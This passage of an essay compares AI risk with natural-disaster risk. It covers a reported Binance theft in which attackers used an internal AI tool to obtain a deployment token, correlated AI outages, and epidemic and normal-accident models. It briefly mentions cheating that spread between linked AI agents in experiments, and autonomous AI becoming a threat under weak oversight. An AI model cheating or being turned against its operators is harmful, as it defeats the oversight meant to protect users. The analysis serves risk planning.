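However, records of natural hazards are less reliable than they look. Before 2011, Japanese government forecasters expected earthquakes of about magnitude 7.5 to 8 off the coast of Miyagi. The Tohoku earthquake that year was about magnitude 9 and released roughly 30 times as much energy as a magnitude 8 earthquake. Climate change also makes old flood records a poorer guide to future floods, as *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argues. Disaster planners therefore also have to prepare for events outside their records.

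Disaster researchers have evidence that AI researchers lack. For example, geologists found sand that a tsunami had carried far inland in 869, a warning of what the Miyagi coast could suffer. A model released last month has no such record of past failures. However, an operator can record exposure and coping capacity, such as how many patients use a tool each day and how many a nurse can advise without it. Much of that information will still be useful after the model changes.

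### The hijacked tool at Binance

An AI system can be exposed to an attack, be part of the defense against it, and become part of the hazard once attackers control it. Natural disasters are different, because an earthquake can't take over a town's fire engines and use them to do more damage.

The first infection at Binance began when an engineer who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement, according to *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). The engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, which developers use to install other software. In September, the attackers posed as recruiters and sent a second engineer a coding test containing malware, which Binance's security software didn't detect.

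On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) adds that the AI tool helped them get a token, a digital credential that let them deploy software inside the company. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script against the service that authorizes payments from the wallets. Within four minutes, they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then took bitcoin and other currencies. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

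The internal tool was exposed because the attackers could reach it, and it became part of the hazard when they used it against the wallets. Binance also relies on AI for defense, and it credits its detection systems with blocking $6.69 billion in attempted fraud and scams in its 2025 financial year, slightly more than the thieves took in October. As far as the November reports show, the hijacked tool was not one of those systems, so the case documents all three roles within one company but no single system that filled more than two.

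AI may not have been essential to the theft. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. Segal considers the use of the victim's own AI new, but says of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Those steps depended on a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. An ordinary internal program with the same access might have worked just as well for the thieves. Landymore's headline blames "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain language and let AI write it, but Binance had caught the resulting infection, whose lasting effect was to reveal who worked on the wallets.

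Segal recommends that engineers run unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. Segal also recommends that companies promise not to punish staff who report that a job interview has infected their computer, because reporting it reveals that they were looking for another job. Segal doesn't know whether this affected Binance. Neither measure requires predicting what the malicious code will do.

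If an AI system is part of the defense, switching it off can increase the risk. Suppose a bank's AI filter prevents £6 million of fraud a year, and a hijacked filter would cost the bank £50 million. The bank should keep the filter unless the yearly chance of a hijacking is above 12%. It could do better by letting the filter flag payments but not make or approve them. A hijacking might then cost only £10 million, which would raise the threshold to 60%.

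Protections against natural hazards can also be hazards. The Banqiao dam in China, built partly to control floods, collapsed during a typhoon in August 1975, and tens of thousands of people died. Unlike Binance's tool, however, a dam can't help anyone find a way past the other defenses.

### Help from outside

After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, dozens of countries sent rescue teams. They could help because their own cities were undamaged. If the whole world relies on the same AI model, its failure may leave no undamaged region to send help.

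Suppose a country has ten regions, each with 100 spare nurses, and a region that loses its AI needs 400 extra nurses. The regions pool their 1,000 spare nurses.

| Regions that lose their AI | Spare nurses for each affected region | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | Yes |
| 3 | 333 | No |
| 10 | 100 | No |

The arrangement fails when three regions are affected, long before every region is. A country that has practiced only for local outages could easily overestimate how well it would cope with a wider one.

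Liu and colleagues see the same danger in globalization, which they argue erodes resilience by making solutions alike everywhere. They also worry that practices and ideas are becoming more alike. If every hospital in the world organized triage around AI, none could show the others how to manage without it.

An AI outage is easier to cope with than an earthquake in one respect, because it leaves people and buildings unharmed. Local workers such as nurses are still available, so if they have kept up their skills, the affected region can do much of the work itself. An AI failure that damaged power stations or water supplies would remove that advantage.

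Governments can also deliberately create an outside by keeping some regions on a different model, or on none. By the arithmetic above, supplying enough nurses would require eight of the ten regions to stay unaffected, which would be expensive. A much smaller outside could still supply anything easy to copy. For example, one region that still does triage by hand could send its paper forms and working rules to the other nine in an afternoon, and train their staff by video.

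Some natural disasters also leave few places unaffected. The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 cooled the Northern Hemisphere so much that harvests failed the next year in Europe and North America. But eruptions that large are rare, whereas companies around the world routinely use the same AI models.

### The choice to build

A developer can decide not to release an AI model, whereas nobody can prevent an earthquake. Zanotti and colleagues themselves note that when a hazard comes from human action, people can withdraw the dangerous technology from the market. A government that concentrates on outage drills might neglect that option and leave hospitals to pay for a danger that somebody else created. The Federation of American Scientists supports resilience, but adds that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

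Liu and colleagues describe how such neglect could arise when policymakers who lack the will to make costly changes adopt a simple remedy as a symbol and stop there. But their examples, such as subsidies for technical research on AI safety, are remedies aimed at the hazard. A minister could use a research grant as an excuse for inaction as easily as a hospital drill. Researchers could test whether spending on preparation displaces regulation by comparing how strictly governments regulate developers before and after they fund preparation.

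The choice to build AI also belongs to very few people. A hospital in Portugal has no say in what a company in California releases, so the comparison with natural disasters fits the hospital's situation well. It doesn't fit the developer, which controls the release, and it is almost as poor a fit for a government with power over the developer.

Many disaster researchers reject the idea of a purely natural disaster. In their 1976 *Nature* paper *Taking the Naturalness out of Natural Disasters*, the geographers Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued that disasters were becoming more common because people were becoming more vulnerable. They saw no sign of a matching change in geology or climate.

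In early 2010, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake killed about 500 people in Chile, and a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed far more in Haiti, where estimates range from under 100,000 to about 300,000. Chile had enforced strict building codes for decades, while many buildings in Haiti's capital were too weak to withstand the shaking. The Haitian earthquake also struck much closer to a large city, so building standards don't explain the whole difference.

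On this view, people's choices turn natural hazards into disasters, just as they do with AI. This makes the two more alike, but a developer can delay a model, while Chile's government had no control over the strength of the earthquake. Disaster researchers also use the argument to hold officials responsible for weak buildings and bad planning, and by the same reasoning, AI developers can't excuse a failure as bad luck.

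### Other models of risk

Epidemiologists, security analysts and sociologists have their own ways of describing risk, and each is better than the three-part equation for certain AI failures.

| Model | What it captures better | What it captures poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Failures that pass from one system to the next | A fault in a shared model that strikes every user at once |
| Threat, vulnerability and consequence | Attackers with aims and abilities | Accidents, and how many people are within reach |
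| Normal accidents | Small failures that combine | Deliberate attacks, and how likely a failure is |

Epidemic models track how many new cases each case causes. If an outbreak starts with one infected computer and each infected computer infects two others, the tenth round has 1,024 new infections. If every computer has half as many connections, each infects only one other, and the tenth round has one new infection. Halving exposure therefore reduces new infections in that round by 99.9%, whereas the three-part equation would predict a 50% reduction.

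The cheating that spread between linked AI agents in the experiments described earlier fits this pattern. So does NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems in 2017 and did damage far beyond its original target. Other people's precautions protect you in an epidemic, but they put you in more danger when they divert attacks to you. The Federation of American Scientists notes that polio vaccination reduced both people's vulnerability and the threat itself, because the virus had fewer people to spread through. Epidemic models are little help with a faulty update that a provider sends to all its customers, because the customers don't catch it from one another.

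Security agencies often define risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat covers the people who might cause harm, their intentions and their abilities. An analyst using this formula has to say who might attack and why, which isn't necessary when describing a hazard. This is a drawback when nobody knows what will fail, because there may be no attacker to name. The formula also includes the number of people within reach in consequence instead of listing it separately, as the EU's AI Act does with severity.

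The Federation of American Scientists uses the formula but calls it a heuristic, partly because attackers adapt and vulnerabilities shift in response to defenses. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Five of ten hospitals have weak security, and attackers target five of the ten. Attacks succeed at the weak hospitals and fail at the others. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 2.5 break-ins across the ten hospitals. That is correct on average if attackers choose at random, but if they can tell which hospitals are weak, they will target those and break into all five. The Federation adds that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur for autonomous AI, since weak oversight could turn the system itself into a threat.

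Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Jackson applied to AI, starts with the system rather than a hazard. It concerns systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly coupled that a failure spreads faster than operators can diagnose it. A system of 50 parts has 1,225 pairs that might interact badly. Adding ten safeguards raises that to 1,770, about 44% more. The safeguards may still be worthwhile, but each is also a new part that can fail. The Binance theft resembles one of Perrow's accidents because it combined several ordinary weaknesses. But the attackers looked for those weaknesses and combined them on purpose, so the security formula describes the theft better.

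Other researchers were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, and found organizations that ran dangerous systems safely for years. These organizations did so by watching for small failures, learning from them and letting the people closest to a problem stop the work. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, which is spread across many organizations, often acts faster than people can follow and is hard to inspect.

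Neither theory gives a probability, but Perrow's suggests that loosening the coupling can reduce risk without one. If an insurer makes its AI claims agent wait two hours before any payment above £10,000, staff have time to stop a wrong payment, whether it came from a bug, a hijacking or an unforeseen combination of faults, though honest customers with large claims would also wait two hours longer for their money.
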